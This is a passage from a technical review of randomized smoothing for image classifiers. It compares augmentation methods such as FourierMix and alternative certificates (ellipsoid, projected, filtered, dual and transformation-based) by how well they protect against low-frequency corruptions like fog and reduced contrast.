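Sun and colleagues adapted both methods to randomized smoothing by adding Gaussian noise to half of the images in each training batch. AutoAugment raised the smoothed classifier's average certified radius (ACR) only from 0.187 to 0.201 on fog and from 0.137 to 0.158 on contrast, and lowered it from 0.461 to 0.411 on clean images. Accuracy and ACR are different measures, so these changes aren't directly comparable with Yin and colleagues' results. But they fit the earlier suggestion that smoothing noise hides low-contrast scenes, an effect that training on varied images can't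 fully undo.

### How FourierMix alters a picture

Sun and colleagues designed their own method, FourierMix, to disturb every spatial frequency in proportion to its strength in the picture. It alters each training image in four steps:

1. Take the Fourier transform and multiply the amplitude of every wave by a random factor between 1 − s_A and 1 + s_A.
2. Shift the phase of every wave by a random angle of up to s_P in either direction.
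3. Transform back to pixels and blend the result, in random proportions, with a copy of the original that has undergone a random affine transformation (such as a rotation, shift or shear).
4. Repeat the first three steps to make several pictures, average them with random weights and blend the average with the original.

In the 2021 version of the study, the last step produces three images, as in AugMix. On CIFAR, s_A is one of five values from 0.2 to 0.6, and s_P is one of five angles from 15 to 45 degrees. Limiting the phase shift keeps the object recognisable. ImageNet images tolerate larger phase shifts, so s_P ranges from 45 to 135 degrees for them.

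The phase shifts come from a Gaussian distribution cut off at s_P. Its standard deviation is 5 radians, or about 286 degrees, which is so much larger than the permitted range that all shifts within it are almost equally likely.

Before any blending, the first two steps change a typical wave by about 19 per cent of its amplitude at the mildest CIFAR settings and 57 per cent at the strongest. Because the change scales with amplitude, its energy follows the image's spectrum and is mostly in low-frequency waves, unlike the energy of Gaussian noise.

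FourierMix provides the coarse disturbances that Gaussian augmentation lacks, but it seldom lowers an image's contrast by much, because its random factors strengthen some waves and weaken others. Blending differently transformed copies lowers the contrast somewhat, mostly in fine detail.

### Consistency at two levels

FourierMix comes with a loss called hierarchical consistency regularization. For each training image, the program takes the original and two FourierMix versions and adds two random samples of Gaussian noise to each, making six noisy pictures. The loss compares predictions first among noisy copies of the same version and then across the three versions:

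L = (1/3) Σ [λ KL(p_j ‖ p) + η G_j].

The sum runs over the three versions. Here p_j is the average prediction on the noisy copies of version j, and p is the average over all three versions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. G_j is the average, over the noisy copies of version j, of the divergence between the prediction on each copy and p_j. On CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues set λ to 40 and η to 10.

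G_j works like the consistency regularization of Jeong and Shin. The other term resembles AugMix's loss and encourages the classifier to make the same prediction on an altered image as on the original.

A separate classification loss compares predictions with the correct label only for noisy copies of the original image, so the FourierMix versions affect training only through the consistency loss.

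### The separate gains on CIFAR-10

The table shows the ACR on clean images and on the three groups of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C. The last column gives the drop from clean images to low-frequency corruptions. "Consistency" means agreement between noisy copies for Gaussian augmentation, and between altered versions for FourierMix and FACT (described below).

| Training | Clean | High | Mid | Low | Drop on low |
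|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.461 | 0.435 | 0.353 | 0.301 | 35% |
| Gaussian with consistency | 0.535 | 0.520 | 0.451 | 0.346 | 35% |
| AugMix | 0.452 | 0.449 | 0.383 | 0.324 | 28% |
| AugMix with two-level loss | 0.520 | 0.497 | 0.444 | 0.369 | 29% |
| FourierMix | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.386 | 0.326 | 28% |
| FourierMix with consistency | 0.522 | 0.504 | 0.454 | 0.375 | 28% |
| FourierMix with two-level loss | 0.535 | 0.521 | 0.473 | 0.384 | 28% |
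| FACT with consistency | 0.503 | 0.478 | 0.406 | 0.345 | 31% |

Adding consistency training to Gaussian augmentation enlarges the radii in every group but leaves the low-frequency drop at 35 per cent. FourierMix alone slightly lowers the clean ACR but reduces the drop to 28 per cent. Together, FourierMix and the two-level loss raise the low-frequency ACR by 0.083, slightly more than the sum of the gains from consistency training alone (0.045) and FourierMix alone (0.025).

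Gaussian augmentation with consistency and FourierMix with the two-level loss can be compared most directly, because both have a clean ACR of 0.535. FourierMix is 11 per cent better on low-frequency corruptions, 5 per cent better on mid-frequency ones and no better on high-frequency ones. We would expect this pattern if FourierMix made the classifier less sensitive to coarse disturbances.

However, most of the overall improvement comes from consistency. Adding consistency to Gaussian augmentation raises the ACR, averaged over all fifteen corruptions, from 0.363 to 0.439, and FourierMix with the two-level loss reaches 0.460. Sun and colleagues report a total gain of 26.7 per cent over Gaussian augmentation, but the gain over Gaussian augmentation with consistency is only about 5 per cent.

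They also say FourierMix helps to eliminate spectral bias. It reduces the bias, but the best version still loses 28 per cent of its ACR on low-frequency corruptions, compared with only 3 per cent on high-frequency ones. Its ACR falls 49 per cent below its clean value on fog, to 0.275, and 59 per cent below on contrast, to 0.220. With Gaussian augmentation alone, those drops are 59 and 70 per cent.

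Varying the images seems to matter more than designing the augmentation around the spectrum. With the two-level loss, FourierMix beats AugMix by 3 per cent on clean images and by 5, 7 and 4 per cent on high-, mid- and low-frequency corruptions respectively. Its advantage is not concentrated at low frequencies, where both methods lose almost the same proportion of their average certified radius (ACR).

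The results on CIFAR-100 are similar. The low-frequency drop is 45 per cent for Gaussian augmentation, 43 per cent with consistency and 36 per cent for FourierMix with the two-level loss.

The benefit may also depend on the network. In tests by Sun and colleagues with low-frequency corruptions, FourierMix raised the share of images correctly labelled and certified at radius 0.25 from 44.6 to 52.2 per cent for a 110-layer network, but only from 42.8 to 46.2 per cent for an 18-layer one.

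### Mixing the spectra of two pictures

FACT is another way of training on altered spectra. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization*, designed it to help networks recognise objects in unfamiliar styles, such as sketches after training on photographs and paintings. It combines the amplitudes of two training pictures x and x′ as

(1 − λ)A(x) + λA(x′),

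where λ is random, and keeps the phases of x. Since the phases preserve the outlines of objects, changing the amplitudes should teach a network to rely on those outlines.

The original method also has its own consistency loss, which compares the network's predictions with those of a "teacher", a second copy whose weights are a running average of the network's earlier weights. In tests on four collections of digits, each network was trained on three and tested on the fourth, with each collection held out in turn. FACT averaged 81.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.7 per cent for ordinary training.

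In Sun and colleagues' certified test, FACT did no better than Gaussian augmentation with consistency on low-frequency corruptions, and did worse on the other corruption groups. Sun and colleagues say FACT did worse than FourierMix because it lacks control over which frequencies it disturbs.

This explanation is uncertain because two photographs usually have amplitudes of similar size at any given frequency, so mixing them also disturbs each frequency roughly in proportion to its strength. FourierMix also differs in that it shifts phases and blends in rotated or shifted copies. Testing FourierMix without the phase shifts, and then without the copies, would show which of these differences matters.

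### Smaller gains on ImageNet

FourierMix adds much less on ImageNet-C:

| Training | Clean | All corruptions | High | Low | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.600 | 0.256 | 0.385 | 0.155 | 0.013 | 0.027 |
| Gaussian with consistency | 0.736 | 0.395 | 0.581 | 0.220 | 0.013 | 0.039 |
| AugMix with consistency | 0.717 | 0.391 | 0.550 | 0.238 | 0.041 | 0.064 |
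| FourierMix with consistency | 0.751 | 0.399 | 0.564 | 0.242 | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| FourierMix with two-level loss | 0.750 | 0.397 | 0.567 | 0.239 | 0.039 | 0.069 |

Sun and colleagues report a gain of 55.9 per cent over Gaussian augmentation, but nearly all of it comes from consistency training. Gaussian augmentation with consistency training already reaches an overall ACR of 0.395, and FourierMix raises this only to 0.399. It gains 10 per cent on low-frequency corruptions and loses 3 per cent on high-frequency ones. The ACR on fog triples but is still only about 5 per cent of the clean value.

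The two-level loss brings no further improvement on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a strict penalty enlarges the certified radii of some images but makes the classifier mislabel others, leaving the average radius about the same.

FourierMix does better on ImageNet-C̄, the second set of corruptions, where its ACR is 0.413, compared with 0.395 for Gaussian augmentation with consistency. The whole gain comes from two of the ten corruptions. On brown noise the ACR rises from 0.395 to 0.544, and on plasma, a cloudlike random pattern, it doubles from 0.113 to 0.227. On the other eight it falls by about 0.01 on average.

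The fog in ImageNet-C also comes from a plasma pattern, but it lowers the scene's contrast. FourierMix may therefore help a classifier handle the haze but not the lost contrast. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two corruptions also differ in strength.

### A test set for each frequency range

Methods can rank differently on different benchmarks. With smoothing, AutoAugment beats Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10-C (an ACR of 0.372 against 0.363) but not on CIFAR-10-C̄ (0.304 against 0.314). Sun and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between AutoAugment's operations and the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, and to its limited coverage of the spectrum. They also found that most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C̄ are at low and middle frequencies, so a good average there is only weak evidence of robustness at high frequencies.

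They built CIFAR-10-F, described earlier, and its counterpart CIFAR-100-F to complement these benchmarks. Each contains 192 test sets, which differ in the noise's centre frequency, strength and exponent α. A larger α gives narrower noise.

On CIFAR-10-F, AugMix with consistency did better than Gaussian augmentation with consistency at low frequencies and worse at high ones, and the two curves crossed in the middle of the spectrum. FourierMix with the two-level loss had the most even results across frequencies. Its average ACR was 11.8 per cent higher than that of AugMix with the same loss on CIFAR-10-F, and 16.0 per cent higher on CIFAR-100-F.

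These margins warrant caution because the same researchers built both FourierMix and the CIFAR-F test, and both use Fourier operations. FourierMix changes each wave in proportion to its amplitude in the image, and the noise in CIFAR-F also follows the image's amplitude, within limits. FourierMix therefore trains a network on disturbances whose spectra resemble those in the test, particularly when α is small.

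Sun and colleagues reply that the two have different formulas and produce visibly different patterns, and that FourierMix also does well on benchmarks made by others. This is true, but its lead over AugMix is smaller on those benchmarks, at 5.3 per cent on CIFAR-10-C, 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10-C̄, and 4.8 and 7.6 per cent on the CIFAR-100 versions. These results are therefore the safer estimate of FourierMix's advantage.

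The broader kinds of noise in CIFAR-F are also less distinct than their centre frequencies suggest. Under Mao and Li's power law, and without the limits on amplitude, noise centred on sixteen cycles with α = 0.5 would be about ten times stronger at one cycle than at sixteen. Even at α = 1 it would be more than twice as strong. The limits reduce these ratios, but many of the test sets with a high centre frequency may still contain a lot of coarse noise. The sets with α of 2 or 3 separate the frequencies much better.

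### Adapting the network to corrupted pictures

Another approach adapts an already trained network to corrupted images. Many networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale internal signals using averages and variances recorded during training. Test-time adaptation replaces these statistics with new ones computed from unlabelled corrupted images. A method called TENT also tunes the layers' scales and offsets to make the network's predictions more confident.

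This can help ordinary networks considerably. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, new batch normalization statistics reduced an ordinary network's corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2, on a scale where AlexNet, an early network, scores 100.

Adaptation did not help smoothed classifiers. The certificate assumes a fixed base classifier, so the network can't keep adapting while it classifies noisy copies of an image. Sun and colleagues therefore adapted it once for each corruption, using 500 corrupted images, and then certified it. The average ACR on CIFAR-10-C fell slightly, from 0.363 to 0.356 with new statistics and 0.357 with TENT. On fog, it fell from 0.187 to 0.181 and 0.182, respectively.

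Sun and colleagues think that 500 images were too few and that the network became biased towards them. The smoothing noise may be another reason, because rescaling a low-contrast picture inside the network strengthens the added noise by the same factor. Repeating the test with more images would help to separate these explanations, since the ACR should improve if the sample size was the problem.

### Specialists for different frequencies

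*Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) proposes RoHL, a method that averages the predictions of two networks, one specialised in resisting high-frequency corruptions and the other in resisting low-frequency ones. Both networks started from the same kinds of varied augmentation.

The high-frequency specialist trains further on Gaussian noise and blur. Its loss also includes the total variation of the first layer's outputs, which is the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring values. This penalty smooths the outputs and suppresses responses to pixel noise.

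The low-frequency specialist is also trained on images with altered contrast. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, this improved its results on fog, frost and brightness as well as on contrast, and left its clean error at 11.8 per cent. Yin and colleagues' training on fog noise had not improved results on fog, although their networks and datasets were different. This supports the view that a network needs training on scenes with reduced contrast as well as on coarse noise.

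On the full ImageNet-C, RoHL had a corruption error of 47.9, compared with 51.9 for a pair of networks without specialisation. Its error on unaltered images was also lower, at 22.7 per cent against 24.0 per cent. Part of this advantage comes from training on Gaussian noise and contrast changes, which also appear in the test set. Photographs of road traffic in real bad weather provide a more independent test, and on those taken in fog, RoHL misclassified 17.7 per cent of objects, compared with 19.0 per cent for the unspecialised pair.

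As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured RoHL's certified radii. In principle, RoHL could be certified through smoothing, with the average of its two networks as the base classifier. But both specialists would have to train on the smoothing noise, which might make them too similar for averaging to help much. The low-frequency specialist's contrast training could be tested in a smoothed classifier without the other specialist.

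### Showing coarse pictures first

The order in which training introduces different frequencies can also affect a network's robustness. *FastDINOv2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed this order for DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images. For the first three quarters of training, the network trained on images shrunk to half their usual width and height, which removes fine detail. It then trained on full-size images with Gaussian noise added to a random square patch.

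They tested each step on a corrupted 100-class version of ImageNet:

| Images | DINOv2 | Coarse pictures first | Coarse first, then noise patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Fog | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.9% |
| Frost | 43.8% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Contrast | 51.5% | 55.2% | 56.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 32.1% | 29.6% | 57.5% |
| All corruptions | 46.8% | 46.6% | 52.9% |

Starting training with coarse pictures made the network slightly better on low-frequency corruptions and worse on noise. Zhang and colleagues infer that the network came to rely more on fine detail because that detail appeared late in training. Adding the noise patches then greatly improved performance on noise and preserved the gains on contrast and frost. The patches leave the rest of each picture clean, so the network can still learn from fine detail there.

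The improvement in robustness disappeared with a bigger network and the full ImageNet. The error on ImageNet-C was 56.7 per cent, compared with 56.5 per cent for DINOv2, and clean accuracy fell from 77.8 to 76.2 per cent. The main benefit at that scale was shorter training, which took 10.3 days instead of 16.6.

FastDINOv2 also appears to have no published certified results. Randomized smoothing would require the final stage to add noise to the whole image instead of to patches, leaving the network no clean regions from which to learn fine detail. The coarse-first stage could still be combined with Gaussian augmentation, but its gain on fog was only about one point even without smoothing.

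## Changing the smoothing noise or the kind of certificate

FourierMix and the other training methods change the base classifier, but the certified region is still a ball that extends equally far at every spatial frequency. Using stronger smoothing noise at low frequencies would make the region extend further at those frequencies than at high ones.

### From a ball to an ellipsoid

Write a picture as a sum of cosine and sine waves, each scaled to norm 1, so that every wave f has one real coefficient. Add independent Gaussian noise to each coefficient, with standard deviation σ_f. If the top class receives a share pA of the votes, the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every perturbation whose coefficients δ_f satisfy

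√(Σ (δ_f/σ_f)²) < Φ⁻¹(pA).

The proof starts by dividing each coefficient by its own σ_f. The noise then has standard deviation 1 in every direction, so the ordinary result of Cohen and colleagues applies and gives a ball of radius Φ⁻¹(pA). The same division turns a perturbation δ_f into δ_f/σ_f, which gives the formula. If every σ_f equals σ, the formula reduces to the usual radius.

In the original units, the ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends σ_f Φ⁻¹(pA) along wave f. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) proves the same guarantee for noise reshaped by any invertible matrix, which includes noise set separately for each wave.

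The translation back to pixels is exact because the Fourier transform is linear and invertible. Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, describe an audio case where no such translation exists. Many audio classifiers convert a recording into log-mel features, a compressed description of its spectrum from which the recording can't be recovered. On environmental sounds, adding noise to these features certified 68.4 per cent of recordings at some positive radius, while adding it to the waveform certified 65.5 per cent. But the higher figure is for changes to the features, so it doesn't show greater robustness to changes in the sound itself.

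### Certifying a change in brightness

Suppose we want to certify that adding 0.1 to every value of a 32-by-32 colour picture leaves the label unchanged. This shift has norm 5.54 and lies along a single direction. With the usual sampling, a certificate can reach at most about 3.81 standard deviations of the noise, so the noise in that direction needs a standard deviation of

5.54 / 3.81 ≈ 1.45.

Spread over 3,072 values, this is a random change in brightness of only 0.026 per value, or about seven steps on the 0-to-255 scale. If all other directions keep σ = 0.25, the expected squared norm of the noise rises by about 1 per cent. The average brightness of CIFAR-10 pictures already varies by roughly 0.15 between pictures, so the extra noise hides very little.

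The certificate covers the full shift of 0.1 only if every sampled vote agrees. With 90 per cent of the votes, it would cover a shift of 0.034, still almost six times what equal noise of 0.25 covers with the same votes. A brightness shift also reduces the size of the other perturbations the certificate can cover. At the sampling limit, a brightness shift of 0.05 would lower the maximum norm of any other perturbation from 0.95 to 0.82.

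### Limits of stronger coarse noise

The ellipsoid can't certify robustness that the classifier lacks. The two-feature linear classifier from the discussion of noise training shows how much of the gain comes from the certificate and how much from the classifier. The table gives results for the average picture of one class, with the same noise in training and smoothing and with exact vote shares.

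| Noise on coarse / fine feature | Coarse shift: certified | Coarse shift: flips label | Fine shift: certified | Fine shift: flips label | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.62 | 1.16 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 87% |
| 1 / 0.25 | 1.04 | 1.30 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 90% |

Stronger coarse noise raises the certified coarse shift by about two thirds, but the coarse shift needed to flip the label grows by only 12 per cent. Most of the gain therefore comes from certifying robustness that the classifier already had under equal noise. The certified fine shift, however, falls by more than half.

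Accuracy rises in this example because the fine feature is still informative when the coarse one becomes noisy. A photograph may have no such fine feature, because noise of 0.25 already hides much of its fine detail. If we raised the noise to 1.45 on all 48 of the coarsest waves in each channel, and not only on overall brightness, the noise would be stronger than the picture at 44 of them, by Mao and Li's power law. The classifier would then lose much of the coarse content it relies on.

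*Position* describes smoothing's guarantee as one against additive perturbations, which makes fog a further difficulty. Any corrupted image can be written as the original plus a difference, but for fog and reduced contrast that difference is large and depends on the image.

When σ = 0.25, a typical CIFAR-10 picture lies about 44 standard deviations of the noise from uniform grey, so halving its contrast moves it about 22. The certificate covers at most 3.81 standard deviations, which corresponds to a contrast reduction of about 9 per cent. To certify a halving, the noise would have to be strong enough that the picture lies within 7.6 standard deviations of grey. This requirement holds however the noise is distributed between frequencies. Noise that is equal in all directions would need a standard deviation of about 1.45.

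### Noise that differs between pixels

In their experiments, Hong and colleagues give each pixel its own noise level. They don't use a general matrix because it would need 150,528 rows and columns for an ImageNet picture. Setting the noise by frequency would also avoid that problem, since it needs one number per wave and a fast Fourier transform.

The study compares three ways of choosing the noise levels: a fixed pattern with less noise at the centre of the picture, a pattern learned for the whole dataset, and a network that chooses the levels for each picture, along with an offset to add to it. The network gave by far the largest gains. On CIFAR-10 it certified 65 per cent of images at radius 2.25, compared with 23 per cent for the best earlier method in the study's comparison. On ImageNet it certified 38 per cent at radius 3.5, compared with 19 per cent.

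These gains depend on the questionable assumption that the noise and offset, which the network computes from the clean picture, stay fixed when the picture is perturbed. A deployed classifier receives only the perturbed picture and would compute different settings. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by separately certifying the choice of noise level. Hong and colleagues argue that fixing the settings is enough, but a proof with fixed settings applies only to a classifier that has access to the clean picture.

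In an extreme case, the network could classify the clean picture and encode its prediction in the offset as a large symbol. A base classifier that read only the symbol would then return the same label however the picture was changed. Nothing suggests that Hong and colleagues' network does this, but they do report large offsets. Their fixed and dataset-wide patterns don't have this problem. Those patterns gave small gains in radius, except for the fixed pattern on CIFAR-10, which reduced it.

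Varying the noise level between pixels also can't favour coarse waves over fine ones if the noise in different pixels is independent, because its expected power is then the same at every spatial frequency. For example, a uniform brightening and a checkerboard of the same strength change every pixel by the same magnitude, so they use up the same share of the certificate.

*ANCER* (2021) had already certified ellipsoids chosen for each image. It maximises the ellipsoid's volume, provided the ellipsoid contains the largest ball that noise equal in all directions would certify. To keep its guarantees consistent, it stores the regions it has already certified, and in its most cautious results it abstains wherever two of them overlap.

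Maximising volume is a poor way to reduce spectral bias, because few of the directions are coarse. Hong and colleagues also report a volume-based measure, the geometric mean of the noise levels multiplied by the radius for noise of standard deviation 1. In the brightness example, raising one noise level from 0.25 to 1.45 would increase that mean by only 0.06 per cent, but would extend the certificate almost six times as far in the direction of a visible change.

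### Removing fine detail

Other methods discard part of the image so that the rest can tolerate more noise. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (*Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, 2020) kept the 200 leading principal components of each colour channel in CIFAR-10 and added noise only within them. Noise confined to 200 of a channel's 1,024 dimensions can be about 2.3 times as strong per dimension (√(1024/200)) without increasing its total norm.

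With SmoothAdv-based training, the classifier with the projection had about 65 per cent accuracy on clean images while certifying at least 35 per cent of images at radius 1. SmoothAdv alone had to drop to about 50 per cent clean accuracy to certify as many. SmoothAdv alone did better at very small radii, because the projection removes some useful detail.

The leading components are roughly coarse waves, so this method comes closer than the others to adding extra noise to coarse content. Awasthi and colleagues didn't test whether it helps against coarse corruptions.

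In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) worked out the full region that such a projection protects. The projection discards some components of the image before classification, so a perturbation confined to them can be any size without changing the prediction. The certified region is therefore a cylinder, with a limited radius in the retained directions and no limit in the others. Its volume within the range of valid pixel values was many orders of magnitude larger than that of earlier certificates. But the discarded directions mostly represent fine detail, and smoothed classifiers are already relatively robust to changes in fine detail.

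A filter can have a similar effect. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) applied one to radio signals, where the task is to identify how a signal encodes its data. The signals' energy was concentrated at low frequencies, while adversarial perturbations covered a wider range, so a low-pass filter should remove more of the attack than of the signal.

They tried both possible orders:

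- If the filter comes after the noise, it is part of the base classifier and the ordinary radius applies.
- If the filter comes before the noise, the radius is the ordinary one divided by the filter's Lipschitz constant, which is the most by which it can enlarge a perturbation.

The second rule is conservative for filters that weaken some frequencies more than others. If a filter multiplies wave f by h_f and the program then adds the same noise σ to every wave, this is equivalent to adding noise σ/h_f to the original wave. The ellipsoid formula therefore gives a longer reach at the frequencies the filter weakens. One could implement the brightness example by reducing differences in overall brightness to 17 per cent of their size before adding ordinary noise.

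Filtering raised measured accuracy, which is not a guarantee, by an average of 19.4 and 18.2 percentage points under two common attacks. The spectra of the signal and the perturbation overlapped considerably. With a low cut-off, the filter kept about 64 per cent of the signal's energy and 57 per cent of the perturbation's, averaged over the signal types. For one type, it removed far more of the signal than of the perturbation.

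Photographs are concentrated at low frequencies too, but so is fog, and a low-pass filter lowered accuracy on fog in Yin and colleagues' experiments.

Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, use a filter that adapts to each picture. After adding noise, they divide the picture into superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) and replace each pixel with its patch's average. Averaging n independent noise values divides their standard deviation by √n. Their ImageNet patches averaged about 50 pixels, so the noise's standard deviation fell roughly sevenfold while the outlines of objects remained visible.

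The ordinary certificate still holds because the averaging happens after the noise is added. At the same noise level, the method certified more images than plain smoothing on CIFAR-10 and on ten ImageNet classes. It used standard pretrained networks, which classify noisy images poorly, so the gain might be smaller for networks trained on noise. Averaging over patches leaves a uniform haze unchanged, so the method offers no obvious protection against one.

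### Smoothing two half-size pictures

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels in another way. Despite the similar name, its method is unrelated to Sun, Mao and Vechev's. It divides the picture into two-by-two blocks and puts the pixels on one diagonal of each block into one sub-image and those on the other diagonal into a second. Separate networks label noisy copies of each sub-image, and the smoothed classifier adds up their vote shares.

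If p₁ and p₂ are the top class's shares in the two sub-images, the certified radius is

R = (σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

When the shares are equal, this is √2 times the ordinary radius. The attacker has to reduce the combined vote, and the cheapest way is to split the perturbation equally between the sub-images, so that each receives only 1/√2 of its norm. A designer can use this advantage either to certify larger radii or to reduce the noise. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation, the results were:

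| Method | σ | Accuracy | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 0.25 | 76.2% | 0.43 |
| Two sub-images | 0.18 | 83.4% | 0.50 |
| Two sub-images | 0.25 | 78.1% | 0.56 |

With consistency regularization, the gain at σ = 0.18 was smaller, from 0.55 to 0.57. Xia and colleagues also report gains with a diffusion denoiser, but in that case they recombine the noisy sub-images before denoising. Each network's input then depends on both halves of the perturbation, which the proof doesn't allow for. They justify this by assuming that adversarial perturbations hardly affect the denoiser's estimate of the noise, which isn't guaranteed.

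The certified region is still a ball, so it grows equally at all frequencies. The largest certifiable brightness shift at σ = 0.25 rises only from 0.017 to 0.024. The method might even create a new weakness at the finest frequencies, though Xia and colleagues did not test this. A checkerboard's light squares fall on one sub-image's pixels and its dark squares on the other's, so it uniformly brightens one sub-image and darkens the other. Waves slightly coarser than the checkerboard would similarly appear as broad bands in the sub-images. If the two networks rely on coarse content, these very fine perturbations might do as much damage as coarse ones.

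### What a diffusion denoiser lets through

A diffusion model learns to estimate the noise in pictures with many different noise levels. In diffusion-denoised smoothing, the program adds noise σε to picture x, where ε has standard deviation 1, and selects the step of the model that matches σ. It then subtracts the model's estimate ε̂ in one go. As Hedayatnia and colleagues show, the classifier receives

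x + σ(ε − ε̂).

The second term is the covariate shift that the classifier is trained to withstand. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the denoised images differed more from the originals as σ increased, both in l2 distance and on a measure of visual similarity. Removing the noise in many small steps would be slower and let errors accumulate.

A simple model suggests what happens to perturbations. Suppose the coefficients of photographs were independent Gaussian variables with power P_f. The denoiser with the smallest squared error would then multiply each noisy coefficient by

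P_f/(P_f + σ²).

With Mao and Li's power law and σ = 0.25, the denoiser would keep about 98 per cent of a wave with one cycle per image, 60 per cent at four cycles, 19 per cent at eight and 3 per cent at sixteen. It would filter perturbations in the same way as the picture, removing fine ones and letting coarse ones through. A classifier placed after the denoiser could therefore be more robust to fine perturbations than to coarse ones, even if the classifier itself was not trained on noisy images.

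This denoiser is tuned to coefficients of normal strength, so it would also leave as much noise in a low-contrast picture as in an ordinary one, which is too much for the fainter scene. This fits the large losses on fog and contrast that Jeong and Shin found after adding smoothing to CLIP. Real diffusion models are not linear, but comparing denoised clear and foggy pictures at each frequency would show how well the linear model describes them.

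### Certificates for one kind of transformation

A certificate can cover a large change if the designer specifies the kind of change in advance. *TSS* (2021) and *GSmooth* (2022) certify classifiers against transformations such as changes in brightness, contrast and blur. The basic method randomises the transformation's setting and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions for the transformed pictures.

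Brightness is the simplest case because adding b₁ to every pixel and then b₂ is the same as adding b₁ + b₂, so the ordinary theorem applies to the single number b. If the random shifts have standard deviation τ, the label stays the same for all shifts smaller than τΦ⁻¹(pA). Certifying a shift of 0.1 at the sampling limit requires τ of about 0.026, as in the ellipsoid example, but the program no longer needs to add noise to individual pixels.

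Contrast changes multiply, so their logarithms add. Halving the contrast changes its logarithm by 0.69. If all the votes agree, a certificate covering this change requires random contrast changes whose logarithms have a standard deviation τ of 0.69/3.81, or 0.18. Most of the random pictures then have between 83 and 120 per cent of the original contrast. This disturbs the picture far less than the pixel noise an l2 certificate would need to cover the same change. If only 90 per cent of the votes agreed, τ would have to be 0.54.

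Gaussian blurs combine by adding their variances, but a variance can't be negative, so Gaussian noise is unsuitable. One can draw the variance from an exponential distribution with mean s instead. In the worst case, the pictures that vote for the top class are the least blurred ones, which further blurring eliminates first. Working through that case shows that the label is constant for any added blur with variance below

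s ln(1/(2(1 − pA))).

For pA = 0.9, the limit is 1.6 times s. Goli and Farnia cite earlier work that smooths over gamma correction, which raises pixel values to a power. Applying two corrections in succession multiplies their powers.

The same reasoning could apply to a very simple model of fog that replaces a fraction t of the picture x with a fixed haze H, giving (1 − t)x + tH. Applying the fog twice multiplies the two values of 1 − t, so the values of −ln(1 − t) add, as the variances of blurs do. The exponential formula would then certify any density up to a limit. If the winning class had 90 per cent of the votes, certifying up to t = 0.5 would require random fog whose −ln(1 − t) averages 0.43.

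Such a certificate would hold for only one haze pattern. The fog benchmark draws a new pattern for each picture, and real fog is thicker in front of distant objects. These certificates cover only the pictures that the chosen transformation can produce. The brightness certificate adds noise in only one direction, so even a tiny change to a single pixel lies outside its ellipsoid. Rounding or clipping can also take a picture slightly outside the certified family.

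A designer can add more transformations, but must know how each one combines with the others. Transformation certificates are therefore useful for a camera with a known range of exposures, but they give no guarantee for corruptions the designer did not include.

### Missing measurements by frequency

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured certified robustness on images one spatial frequency at a time for asymmetric, projected, dual, partition-based or diffusion-denoised smoothing, or for certificates covering named transformations. Filtered smoothing has a frequency analysis, but it is for radio signals. The certified heat maps of Sun and colleagues cover only classifiers smoothed with equal noise.

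If the smoothing noise were set by frequency, the votes on a clean image would be enough to compute the certified distance along every wave. The votes give pA, and the distance at frequency f is σ_f Φ⁻¹(pA). Measuring how much of the guarantee remains after a strong wave has been added would still require certifying perturbed images, as in the existing heat maps. The results should report the certified distance separately for low and high frequencies, because averaging the smallest distance over the test set would hide any gain at low frequencies.
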